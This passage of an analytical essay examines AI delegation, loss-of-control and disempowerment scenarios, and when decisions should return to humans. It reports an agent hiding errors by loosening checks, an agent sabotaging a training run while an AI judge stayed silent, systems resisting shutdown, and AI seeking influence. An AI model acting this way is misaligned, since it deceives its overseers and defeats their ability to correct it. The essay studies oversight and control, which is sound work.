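An employee who is tempted to take a shortcut knows that she could lose her job over it. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that an AI system lacks this restraint, a difference he calls an accountability asymmetry. For example, an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation could make the run finish by loosening an accuracy check, which would hide that the result is wrong. A scientist who did this knowingly would risk her career. The agent has no career to protect when it makes the choice, though engineers may retrain it or restrict its access afterward.

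Better foresight wouldn't change this. If its developers have rewarded an agent for finishing runs, it might take the shortcut even when it predicts that the shortcut will hide an error.

DeBardeleben considers the objection that nobody expects an autopilot to fear punishment, and that holding the company liable is enough. He agrees that the company should be liable, but replies that the penalty comes after the harm. To prevent the harm, the company has to respond to the threat of liability by adding controls that work before the agent acts, such as narrow permissions and independent approval. He also considers whether penalties could deter future systems that cared about their own survival or reputation. That might work in principle, but a system with something to lose would also have a reason to hide its defects or resist being shut down.

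The argument is conceptual, and it may overstate how much accountability makes people careful. Vasquez risked her job and a criminal conviction, yet she looked away from the road. Fear of punishment probably does more to prevent deliberate misconduct than lapses of attention, and many accidents in this field result from lapses. Training can also make an agent reliably avoid a shortcut without giving it any stake in the result. DeBardeleben accepts that AI systems may outperform people at many tasks. He claims only that organisations trust employees partly because employees have something to lose, and that this reason doesn't apply to an agent.

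He therefore recommends that the process proposing an action should never be the only one to approve it. Using a second AI model as the reviewer may not be enough. In an Anthropic simulation he cites, an AI agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and the AI judge reviewing its work shared the objection and didn't report it.

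## Could gradual delegation end in catastrophe?

Gradual delegation could plausibly lead to a very large accident, since ordinary software has already caused some. Whether it could do irreparable damage is much less certain, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability. Warnings about catastrophe tend to combine three claims: that a single delegated system causes enormous harm, that many smaller failures build up or happen at the same time, and that people lose the power to change course without any single accident. Any of these could end in permanent catastrophe only if people stopped correcting failures as they usually do.

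### One very large accident

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, six reviewers describe how growing reliance on AI could make such an accident possible at Google, even if the model had no hostile aim. In their scenario, a team delegates step by step, as the online shop did, starting with low-risk work such as documentation and small tests. The model then takes over tasks from senior engineers, and eventually it writes most of the new software or runs much of the company's AI research. By then, the staff no longer understand the software well enough to recognise when something has gone wrong, and their safety procedures no longer fit it.

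The reviewers call this "functional loss of control". They argue that people control a system only if they understand its state and can step in when it departs from its task. People can lose both abilities even while the model follows instructions. The only capability the model needs for this to happen is acting autonomously, which developers are trying to improve anyway.

Functional loss of control harms nobody by itself, but it weakens the defences against a later mistake. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, a coding agent changes the settings that route traffic or limit requests. The agent's summary looks reasonable, automated checks pass, and a person approves the change without noticing that it makes an outage more likely. An ordinary variation in demand then sets off a chain of failures in Google Cloud, which disrupts payment processors, airlines and hospitals.

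The reviewers counted an incident as severe if it caused more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 meets this standard, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. But CrowdStrike withdrew the update after about 80 minutes, and ten days later it reported that about 99% of its customers' Windows machines were online again. An accident can therefore be severe without causing permanent damage. For that, a delegated system would have to destroy something irreplaceable or leave people unable to make repairs.

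The reviewers consider the drift into over-reliance highly plausible without robust oversight, and the cloud outage moderately plausible without additional layers of protection. They based these ratings on their own judgement rather than on data about Google. They had little contact with DeepMind, whose safety case didn't specify which teams would use the model or how people would supervise it. Google may already have controls that would stop this kind of accident.

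### What counts as losing control

Warnings about losing control of AI usually refer to control over the AI system itself. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from what people want to achieve. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals, whose outcome isn't already certain, and to achieve them reliably. This requires four things, which the online shop can illustrate:

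- The team must be able to set goals and change them. If nobody can alter what the pricing agent aims for, the team has lost this ability even if the agent works perfectly.
- The team needs a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. Before the shop lost its backups, nobody had sensed that the access key permitted deletion.
- The team needs enough different responses to deal with whatever goes wrong, which researchers in cybernetics call requisite variety. If it can only switch the agent off, it can't correct one wrong price without halting all the agent's other work.
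- The goals of different parts of the system must be compatible. If one agent maximises sales while another minimises stock, the shop may sell goods it doesn't have.

Functional loss of control is mainly a breakdown in people's ability to sense what is happening and intervene. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, and they have often done so in small ways. The definition makes it easier to connect everyday accidents with much larger dangers.

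However, the definition is so broad that it covers both a shop that can't keep its prices right and a society that can't feed itself. Chin and colleagues address this partly by treating control as a matter of degree that can vary between people. They also cite Stix and colleagues, who assess loss of control by its severity and persistence. Persistence is particularly important here because it distinguishes between disasters that people recover from and those they don't.

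### Many failures at once

In the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, AI could cause an existential catastrophe without a single decisive event. In her scenario, which Jedlička (2026) summarises in *Why do we need social singularity?*, AI systems cause a series of less severe harms, including manipulation, security failures, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. These gradually erode trust and weaken economic and political institutions. Eventually the harms converge and set off a collapse that stronger institutions might have prevented.

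Harms accumulate only if people don't repair them quickly enough. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI systems add 100 errors a month to a city's records, and staff find and fix a share *r* of all outstanding errors each month. The number of errors eventually levels off at

outstanding errors ≈ 100 / *r*

If 100 new errors appear each month and staff fix 20% of the outstanding errors monthly, the total settles at about 500. If they fix only 5%, it settles at about 2,000. The total grows without limit only if they stop fixing errors or if new errors arrive faster and faster. The accumulative hypothesis is therefore most convincing for harms that damage the ability to fix errors. For example, manipulation and loss of trust could weaken the courts, newspapers and regulators that normally expose other failures.

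Smaller failures can also become dangerous if they happen at the same time. Suppose 1,000 offices process benefit claims, and each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If each office relies on its own clerk and the clerks' mistakes are unrelated, about ten offices fail on an average day, and more than 30 almost never do. If all the offices use one AI model that fails everywhere at once, the average is still ten, but all 1,000 offices fail on about one day in 100 and none fail on the other days.

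If a central team can restore 50 offices a day, it can easily keep up with the clerks' failures. After the shared failure, it would need 20 days to restore every office, and in the meantime it couldn't send all the claimants to offices that still worked.

In reality, offices that use the same model also have different instructions and data, so their failures would be only partly related. The standard deviation measures how much the daily number of failures varies around its average:

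standard deviation = √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*))

Here *n* is the number of offices, *p* is the chance that each one fails, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two offices' failures.

| Correlation between offices | Average failures a day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 (identical) | 10 | 99.5 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the number of failures vary ten times as much as it would with no correlation. An office manager who checks only her own system's failure rate can't see this danger, because the rate is 1% in every row.

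A shared failure could start with a supplier's update, an outage or an unfamiliar kind of document that reaches every office in the same week. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case add that many copies of a model might together have access to almost an entire network, even if each has only limited permissions. If all the copies made the same mistake, they could do damage that no single copy could.

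Clerks aren't fully independent either, since they follow the same rules and may all misread a new one. A shared system also has an advantage, because one correction can fix an error in every office, though the correction doesn't always reach every machine. CrowdStrike corrected its update quickly, but staff had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand because the machines couldn't stay on long enough to receive the correction.

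### Losing influence without an accident

In "What failure looks like" (2019), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described how people could lose influence gradually while everything appeared to be going well. He argued that machine learning helps people pursue goals they can measure more than goals they can't. For example, a police force can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. An AI system rewarded for lowering that number may do either.

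At first, people notice such problems and improve the measures. As the systems become more complex, people can no longer tell for themselves whether the numbers reflect what they care about. Companies report rising profits and citizens say they feel safe, but the figures mean less and less, and people may never agree on when things went wrong.

The boat that circled for points had the same problem on a small scale, but Christiano's scenario requires people to miss or fail to correct such problems across much of society for years.

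His essay also describes a more sudden failure, in which some AI systems learn to seek influence because this helps them do well in training. A war, cyberattack or natural disaster then puts automated systems in conditions they weren't trained for, and their failures spread to other systems. This would be another shared failure, but it wouldn't be purely an accident if the systems were pursuing their own goals.

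Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader argument that people could lose their influence because institutions no longer need them. It has six premises:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems depend on human work and thought.
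3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. These systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another. A company that grows rich by replacing its workers can spend the money on changing laws or public opinion, which helps it grow richer.
6. If the systems drift away from human interests together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

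Much of the argument depends on the second premise. About 60% of US economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, so companies need people both as workers and as customers. Governments need them as taxpayers. If a government raised most of its money by taxing AI companies' profits, it would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people might be richer than today but have little say in how the economy develops. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompeted them for land, energy and raw materials. Neither outcome requires an AI system to disobey its owner, so Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each system follow its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent either one.

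Oil-rich countries are a partial test of the argument. Their governments can also raise much of their money without taxing wages, and many are autocratic. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so citizens don't always lose their influence when their government becomes financially independent of them. The test is only partial because Norway still needs human workers, officials and soldiers, while the argument is about a world where AI could replace most of them.

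### Why correction might stop working

After an accident, people normally notice the harm, find its cause, agree on a change and carry it out. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX after its second crash until Boeing had changed MCAS, and even Robodebt eventually ended. Anyone who predicts a permanent catastrophe has to explain why this process would fail. Four possible reasons are speed, dependence, lost skill and competition.

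Wiener worried about speed, which can make one accident much worse. But speed is a weaker explanation for permanent failure, because investigators can take their time after an accident. Automatic limits can also act quickly, as the five-second trading pause did in the Flash Crash. Speed would be a more lasting obstacle if suppliers replaced their models so often that each system was out of use by the time investigators finished studying it.

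Dependence makes a system harder to stop. The online shop can pause its agent for a day, but a hospital that has no other way to schedule treatment can't easily do the same. Its managers might know the system makes harmful mistakes and still keep it running because switching it off would hurt more patients that week. They could still repair it or build a replacement if somebody knew how.

Lost skill would make dependence on AI much harder to escape. The colonoscopy studies don't settle whether experienced people lose skill when they use AI, but a shortage of skilled people could develop even if nobody forgot anything. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people and companies will invest less in skills they expect AI to replace. The shortage might become obvious only years later, when experienced workers retired. It would be most dangerous after a shared failure, when thousands of organisations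 needed the same specialists at once.

Competition could stop people from acting even when they understand the problem and know how to fix it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose business to companies that don't. Regulators can deal with this by imposing the same rule on every competitor. When they grounded the 737 MAX, no airline could gain an advantage by continuing to fly it. Rival countries find it harder to agree on such rules, and companies that profit from delegation may use their wealth to weaken domestic rules.

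The most convincing explanation for a lasting failure combines competition with the misleading measures Christiano describes. Few people would see the problem, and those who did would fall behind competitors if they acted alone. The older accidents give only limited support for this. At Boeing, for example, competitive pressure contributed to the danger but didn't prevent the repair after two aircraft crashed. A harm that produced no crash might never create the same pressure to act.

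### The case against

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI will probably transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Companies need time to reorganise their work before they can benefit from a new technology, and they adopt it more slowly where mistakes could kill people. Like Moor, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's ability from its power. They think people can limit that power with narrow permissions, audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, without fully understanding the system.

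Companies also have commercial reasons to keep control. In 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later stopped funding its driverless taxis. On this view, slow delegation is a safeguard, because people can learn from small accidents before they hand over more important decisions.

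The prediction of slow change seems wrong for programming, where Claude Code's automated check went from an option to the default in about five months. That doesn't show that hospitals or power companies will move as fast, because programmers can test and reverse much of their work. The commercial argument is weaker where customers can't see the failure. Everyone could understand what Cruise's car had done, but a job applicant may never find out that a model wrongly rejected them.

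Jedlička criticises gradual scenarios for a different reason. He argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, so the societies they describe slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks people form their own opinions of a new technology and organise for or against it, and that it spreads differently in different countries. On this view, residents in the city records example would complain as errors accumulated, and the city would hire more staff to fix them.

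Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to protect their position. Resistance might fail for this reason, but their argument doesn't establish that it would. Jedlička himself thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause serious conflict before the technology arrives, just as a false rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. His objection therefore counts more against a smooth, unopposed decline than against catastrophe in general.

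Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave the causal steps vague. For example, citizens wouldn't automatically lose influence if their government no longer needed their taxes. Officials would have to cancel elections, ignore their results or move important decisions elsewhere, and other people would have to let them. A more specific account would include who might do this and what the early signs would be.

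Vague steps also make the probability hard to estimate. The argument requires at least four uncertain things to happen: AI replaces most human work, people lose influence as a result, the loss spreads across the economy, government and culture, and people can't reverse it. If each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is

0.8^4 ≈ 41%

If each step is 50% likely, the chance falls to about 6%. Supporters could fairly reply that industry changed politics even though nobody in 1800 could have listed the steps by which it would. That is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but not to prefer the 41% estimate to the 6% one.

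### What 272 experts thought

Saeri, Graham and colleagues published the views of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025.

One of the risks was loss of human agency and autonomy, which covered people delegating key decisions to AI and AI decisions that reduce human control. Possible results included people feeling disempowered or losing mental abilities. Of the 272 experts, 127 claimed expertise in this risk. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more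 than $100 billion in losses.

Loss of human agency wasn't among the five most severe risks, whose average scores ranged from 3.44 to 3.49. But the panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% average chance of causing a catastrophe, even if governments and organisations took practical, cost-effective precautions.

Saeri and colleagues report that experts' typical estimates clustered around "substantial" harm, the middle level, but that experts disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was. An average can hide this kind of disagreement. For example, if nine experts put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and one puts it at 80%, their average is 9.8%, an estimate none of them gave.

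The experts also gave very different reasons for their ratings of the same category. One put the chance of catastrophe from loss of agency at 10%, or 5% with precautions, and cited gradual disempowerment. Another gave a 10% chance of severe harm, the level below catastrophic, and was concerned about suicides among people who depend on AI for emotional support. A third feared that people would come to rely so heavily on millions of interacting agents that they couldn't simply turn them off.

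The scale also does a poor job of measuring a loss of influence that happens without an accident. It covers ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses, and damage to rights and democratic norms, but not the loss of the ability to change course. People could lose much of that ability before 2030 and suffer the consequences later. By contrast, a $100 billion loss counts as catastrophic even if people recover from it. The related risk of over-reliance on AI ranked 20th for severity but eighth when all the experts chose their top three concerns. This difference may be partly because the scale missed something that worried them.

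Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants specialised in AI risk, may have been unusually worried about it and had no proven record as forecasters. They cite forecasting tournaments in which estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Those figures aren't directly comparable. One tournament, for example, set its threshold at 800 million deaths instead of one million.

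## When should a decision go back to people?

A decision should go back to people when nobody can predict the system well enough, its record doesn't cover the work it now does, a mistake could do serious or permanent damage, and a person or a simpler system could do the job acceptably. Few decisions meet all four conditions, so the case for returning control is weak for most of what AI agents do, but strong for a few actions, such as deleting data.

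### The argument and its premises

A return to human control means withdrawing a delegated decision from a system and giving it back to people, for a time or for good. The argument for it has four premises:

1. To delegate a decision safely, an organisation needs either an understanding of the system or a reliable record of its work under the same conditions.
2. Organisations can deploy a system faster than they acquire either one.
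3. A wrong decision could cause large or irreversible harm.
4. People, or a simpler system, can still do the task tolerably well.

If all four hold, the organisation should take the decision back until it understands the system or has a record that covers the new conditions.

The premise about understanding and records is too generous as it stands. Understanding alone doesn't make delegation safe, since the officials behind Robodebt knew exactly how the averaging worked. A record can also mislead if people have been correcting the system's mistakes. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking and gives a formula for it:

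share correct after review = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*

Azevedo calculates that if an agent gets 67% of its outputs right by itself and reviewers catch 70% of its mistakes, 90% of the finished work is correct. A manager who looks only at the finished work might drop the review, and then a third of the work would be wrong. If a weaker agent is right 55% of the time and reviewers catch 65% of the mistakes in the work they check, they have to review at least 85% of its output for 80% of the finished work to be correct. These two results are simple arithmetic, but Azevedo tested his wider theory only in simulations and a partly reconstructed workflow.

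The claim that people deploy AI systems faster than they learn to understand them conflicts with Anthropic's view that people give its models less autonomy than the models could handle. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive make similar claims to Anthropic's, and Anthropic cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. At that rate, people still have to check the model's work. The claim about deployment is wrong for some uses, such as email sorting that a person checks every week.

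How often a mistake could be irreversible depends on whether one counts the tools agents have or the actions they take. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classified 536 tools that agents can use by how far people can undo their effects. Most only read information, but of the 203 that change something, 115 (57%) were in the least reversible class. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. The figures are compatible because agents mostly take harmless actions but often have tools that can do much worse. The classifications are drafts, and the real share could be higher or lower.

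If the last premise covered only people, it would fail for work that exists only because machines do it. Nobody could reprice 20,000 products by hand every hour. The premise also includes simpler systems because the online shop could go back to fixed prices.

### One incident makes the next more likely

These premises help an organisation choose which decisions to take back, but not when to do it or for how long. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, study the timing. They start from the idea that an agent's mistakes can lead to more mistakes. For example, an agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file and then be misled further by the result.

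An action incident is an invalid action, and a state incident is a false belief or claim about the project. In one recorded session, an agent tried to open a script at the wrong location, although its own earlier search had found the correct location. Three minutes later it reported that a piece of setup was missing, although it had already inspected code that contained it.

The rate of incidents of type *i* at time *t* is

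λᵢ(*t*) = μᵢ(*e*) + Σⱼ ∫ φᵢⱼ(*t* − *s*, *e*) d*N*ⱼ(*s*)

The current rate equals a base rate, μ, plus the remaining effects of all earlier incidents, which the integral adds up. An incident of type *j* at time *s* contributes φᵢⱼ, which shrinks over time. The supervisor's checking effort, *e*, is assumed to lower the rate. Statisticians call this a Hawkes process and also use it to model earthquakes and their aftershocks.

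The supervisor watches the incidents and decides how closely to check the work, how urgently to take it over and how urgently to hand it back. The supervisor aims to get the most from the project after the costs of labour, checking, instability and handovers.

### How well incident history predicts trouble

Yan and colleagues tested only the first part of this idea, that past incidents help predict later ones. They used 163 recorded sessions of coding agents working on five software projects. They fitted two models to 85 of the sessions, one with incident history and one without, then compared the models' predictions on the other 78, which contained 52 incidents.

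The model with history predicted the timing of incidents better by 10.0 nats (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6). A nat is a unit on a logarithmic scale, and a gain of 10 means the model made the observed timings about 23,000 times as likely. This is a factor of only 1.2 for each of the 52 incidents.

The second dataset was a benchmark with 9,017 decisions from 950 runs by 12 AI models. The researchers counted 270 decisions as failures, for instance because the agent called a tool without saying what the tool should do. Knowing an agent's recent mistakes improved the predictions only slightly, by 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions (90% interval 1.9 to 7.0), or a factor of about 1.15 per failure.

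Even this result is tentative. The researchers had already explored the coding sessions before they chose the final test set, and only eight sessions in that set had more than one incident. On an earlier test set of 26 sessions, the gain in timing was 1.9 nats and the 95% interval included zero. Incidents might also cluster because some tasks are hard, without one mistake causing another. In that case the risk would stay high as long as the task stayed hard, and waiting alone would not lower it.

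In the model fitted to the coding sessions, the effect of an incident fades over periods of 0.8 to 3.2 minutes, which the researchers set in advance. A programmer who arrives ten minutes after an incident would find less than 5% of its effect left. If those periods are realistic, an automatic pause would help more than a human takeover.

Yan and colleagues assume that supervision helps. They cite experiments in which human feedback helped models repair code, but their own data don't show what happens when a person takes over. They also assume that the supervisor learns of every incident immediately, which is unrealistic when an obscure functionality does damage unnoticed.

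They then simulated the whole decision on these assumptions. A policy that moved control back and forth did better than leaving either the agent or the person in charge throughout. When the cost of human time rose from 25% below the baseline to 25% above it, the share of time under human control fell from 76% to 14% in runs that started with the agent in charge, and incidents rose from 5.1 to 6.2 a run. A company that pays for supervision but not for all the harm would therefore take control back too rarely.

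### A worked example

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the timing works. Suppose the shop's agent causes 0.1 incidents an hour when nothing has gone wrong recently. Each incident adds 0.5 to that rate, and the addition decays at a rate of 1 an hour, so about 37% of it is left an hour later. An incident costs $500 and supervision costs $200 an hour. Supervision is worth paying for when the rate is above

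$200 / $500 = 0.4 incidents an hour

Three incidents close together raise the rate to 0.1 + 3 × 0.5 = 1.6. The expected loss is then $800 an hour, so the programmer should take over. If nothing else goes wrong, she can hand back after *t* hours, when

0.1 + 1.5 × e^(−*t*) = 0.4, so *t* = ln 5 ≈ 1.6 hours

By then her supervision has cost about $320 and avoided expected losses of about $680.

This calculation assumes that supervision prevents every incident, that handing over control is free, and that incidents don't cause further incidents. Changing the first assumption has the largest effect. If supervision prevents only a share of incidents, the break-even rate is $200 divided by the product of $500 and that share.

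| Share of incidents prevented | Break-even rate per hour | How long to stay in control after three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 | 1.6 hours |
| 50% | 0.8 | 46 minutes |
| 13.6% | 2.9 | Not worth taking over |

The last row uses the share of dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers caught in Anthropic's experiment. If taking over only means approving the agent's requests, the programmer may not be worth what she costs. She would probably have to do the work herself to get the benefit in the first row.

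A handover also costs $50 if she needs 15 minutes to catch up. A single incident raises the rate to 0.6, and taking over for the half hour until it falls to 0.4 would save only about $23, so she should leave the agent in charge. After three incidents, taking over is still worthwhile, with a net saving of about $360. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) builds such costs into its rules for robots and sets a lower threshold for a takeover when the person is attentive.

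Knock-on incidents, however, favor keeping the programmer in control for longer. With these numbers, each incident directly causes half an incident on average, which causes a quarter, and so on, so one incident leads to a total of two, including itself. Preventing one could therefore save up to $1,000. The break-even rate could fall as low as 0.2, and the programmer would stay in control for up to 2.7 hours.

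A quiet period is a good reason to hand control back to the agent if the trouble came from something temporary, such as a false belief the agent was carrying from one step to the next. But the shop's access key would be just as dangerous after a quiet week. When an incident reveals a function nobody knew about, the team should fix it or remove the agent's access to it before handing the decision back.

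### Fixed thresholds

Most organisations can't estimate incident rates, so they need simpler rules. Claude Code, for example, restores manual approval after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This rule resembles the worked example because several blocks in quick succession trigger it.

However, decisions return to people only briefly. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the automated check resumes as soon as the user approves the action. Users can't change the thresholds. When the agent runs non-interactively and can't ask anyone, the blocked action doesn't run once a threshold is reached, but the agent keeps working. At step five, when nobody is watching overnight, the rule might never return a decision to the shop's team.

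The rule also counts blocks rather than harm. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the check lacks information about the user's systems, so a return to manual approval may often be a false alarm. A harmful action that the check doesn't detect isn't counted.

### Earning autonomy one skill at a time

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose giving an agent authority separately for each skill. The agent first observes, then writes drafts that a person reviews in full, then proposes actions for approval, and finally acts alone under monitoring. To move up after the drafting stage, its correction rate must be low and below its level three evaluation periods earlier, and a person must authorise the promotion. If quality drops or the work becomes too unfamiliar, the system demotes the agent automatically.

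This asymmetry is sensible because it makes returning decisions to people easier than delegating more of them, whereas the usual drift is towards more delegation. The rule also stops a good record in one kind of work from counting towards another. The shop's agent could have earned permission to edit code but not to delete volumes, provided the team had listed deletion as a separate skill.

The weak point is the correction rate, which also falls when reviewers miss more mistakes. Suppose a third of an agent's drafts are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70% of the mistakes corrects 23% of the drafts. If she gets tired and catches only 13.6%, she corrects fewer than 5%, and the agent appears to have improved greatly. Weber and Taneja recognise this danger and recommend planting known errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention. These tests are needed even more once the agent acts alone,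 because people then look at its work only when something unusual happens and may make too few corrections to trigger a demotion.

Taken literally, the rule would also block an agent that had never needed a correction, since a rate of zero can't fall further. This flaw would be easy to fix, but it suggests that nobody has used the formula much. Both authors work for a company that develops such a system. Their pilot used only 40 to 60 prompts per test, with an AI model as the judge. The pilot measured the quality of the agent's answers, not whether promotions and demotions happened at the right time.

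### Limits based on reversibility

A third approach is to return to people only the decisions they can't fully undo. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes by reversibility, from R0 to R4. R0 actions change nothing. After an R1 action, people can restore the earlier state exactly, and after an R2 action they can restore it apart from some acceptable difference. R4 is for the least reversible actions, and includes sending information to outsiders and any action the software doesn't recognise. By default, the agent has to ask before taking any action classed R2 or higher.

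An earlier state can be restored exactly only if somebody saved it in full, the user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The PocketOS deletion did not meet these conditions even though the data survived, because only Railway could restore it and customers had already turned up to collect their cars.

This approach suits functions that nobody understood because it depends on what the agent is about to do. The shop's team didn't know that its key permitted deletion, but it could still have required approval for every deletion. The rule would have failed only if the team had classed deletions as reversible because it kept backups, without noticing that the backups were on the volumes the agent could delete.

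Waghmare and Sufi applied their rule to 2,158 recorded runs of an older Claude model. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. Their rule would have required a person's approval for all 29 actions, compared with 18 under a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or changes data. The 11 extra actions were covered because their rule treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak. In the 1,209 harmless runs, their rule would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule. The results don't show how many of the 29 actions a person would have refused to approve.

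Deciding what is reversible also takes judgement. One of the two researchers, with help from an AI system, reviewed 148 of the draft tool ratings. He agreed with 75 and chose a less reversible class for 67. In their experiments, restoring a saved file sometimes erased changes someone else had made since the agent's edit. A team should therefore practise undoing an action before relying on being able to undo it.

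Small irreversible effects can also add up, as with the 47 price rises that each passed a check. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a proposal for military AI agents, addresses this with an "irreversibility budget". Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible), and the agent must stop for new authorisation when the total reaches a limit. If the shop scored each 1% price rise at 0.05 and set the limit at 0.5, the agent would have to stop after ten rises, with the price up about 10% instead of 60%.

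For the shop, I'd expect reversibility to matter most.

It is the only one of these rules that could have stopped the deletion without an earlier warning, a separate list of skills, or knowledge of what the key permitted.

### People may do worse than the system

Returning a decision to people can cause harm if they decide badly, as in Moor's example of the computer-driven cars. Anthropic's experiment with the testers supports his point for one task, recognising dangerous commands.

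The objection holds for frequent decisions with quick, clear results, where somebody has compared people and the system on the same cases. Screening orders for fraud and spotting dangerous commands are likely examples. An organisation that returned these decisions to people out of general unease would probably make more mistakes.

The case for leaving a decision with an AI agent is weaker when it rests on a comparison that counts mistakes but ignores their size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent sets one price in 1,000 wrongly and a person one in 100. A person's mistake costs $50, while the agent's costs $2,000 because it repeats the same error across the shop before anyone notices. Mistakes then cost an average of $2 per decision with the agent and 50 cents with the person, even though the agent makes a tenth as many.

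The objection also fails when a new model version or a new set of tools makes the old comparison out of date. People may do badly in the new conditions too, so the team needs a fresh comparison. Until it has one, a simpler system with known limits may be safer than either people or the AI system.

### Delay can cost lives or money

Some decisions, such as emergency braking, can't wait for a person. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If there is too little time, nobody can approve each action, and the choice is between letting the system act alone and not automating the action at all. In the Tempe crash, Uber's system left emergencies to an operator who wasn't watching the road.

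Even in an emergency, though, people can keep the irreversible part of the decision. Suppose that an intruder in the shop's network causes $1,000 of damage a minute, an analyst needs 15 minutes to investigate, and an alarm is genuine 90% of the time. Waiting for her has an expected cost of

0.9 × 15 × $1,000 = $13,500

If wrongly disconnecting a server costs $500, disconnecting it at once has an expected cost of 0.1 × $500 = $50. But if wrongly wiping a server costs $200,000, the expected cost of wiping it at once is $20,000, and it is better to wait. The best plan is to disconnect the server immediately and let the analyst decide whether to wipe it.

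*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that may isolate an email or cut off a user's session by itself, but needs a person's authorisation to wipe data or destroy a credential. The agent must also prepare a way to reverse each action it proposes. Before acting, it tests the action on a simulated copy of the network to check whether it would disconnect something essential.

The objection about delay therefore applies to urgent actions that people can reverse, and to urgent irreversible ones where waiting would clearly do more harm, such as braking before a collision. It doesn't apply when leaving out the person only saves time. Robodebt's letters could have waited for an officer, and most code changes that an agent makes overnight can wait until morning.

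### Rivals will not wait

A company that returns decisions to people may lose business to competitors that don't, and the risk depends on how many decisions it returns. The online shop's programmer would spend 50 minutes a day answering 200 requests. If she had to approve only irreversible actions, and these made up 0.8% of the total as in Anthropic's sample, she would have fewer than two a day. She could spend five minutes on each and need only about eight minutes a day instead of 50, which is unlikely to lose the shop business to a competitor.

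Coding tools already interrupt their users occasionally and remain competitive. Cursor's *Auto-review* describes an automated check that blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats in that mode are interrupted at least once. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto contained a block. These figures come from the vendors and don't show how many more interruptions customers would accept, but they suggest that a tool can compete under a rule that interrupts users only for risky actions.

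The objection is much stronger against returning whole areas of work to people, such as all programming or all pricing, because one company could rarely afford to do that alone. This doesn't show that those decisions are safe to delegate. But where no regulator can bind all the rivals, companies may leave decisions with AI systems even when those decisions ought to go back to people.

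## What does a return to human control take, and what happened when it was tried?

A return to human control works only if people can still do the job, have practised taking it over, and can stop the system without risking their position. Organisations have reversed automation several times, but most paused a system or added a check, and few gave a whole task back to people. Good evidence supports some measures that would make a return easier, but almost none of it involves AI agents.

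### The Navy's throttles

On 21 August 2017 the American destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore. Ten sailors died and 48 others needed medical treatment, according to Naval Safety Command, which calls it the Navy's worst accident in 40 years.

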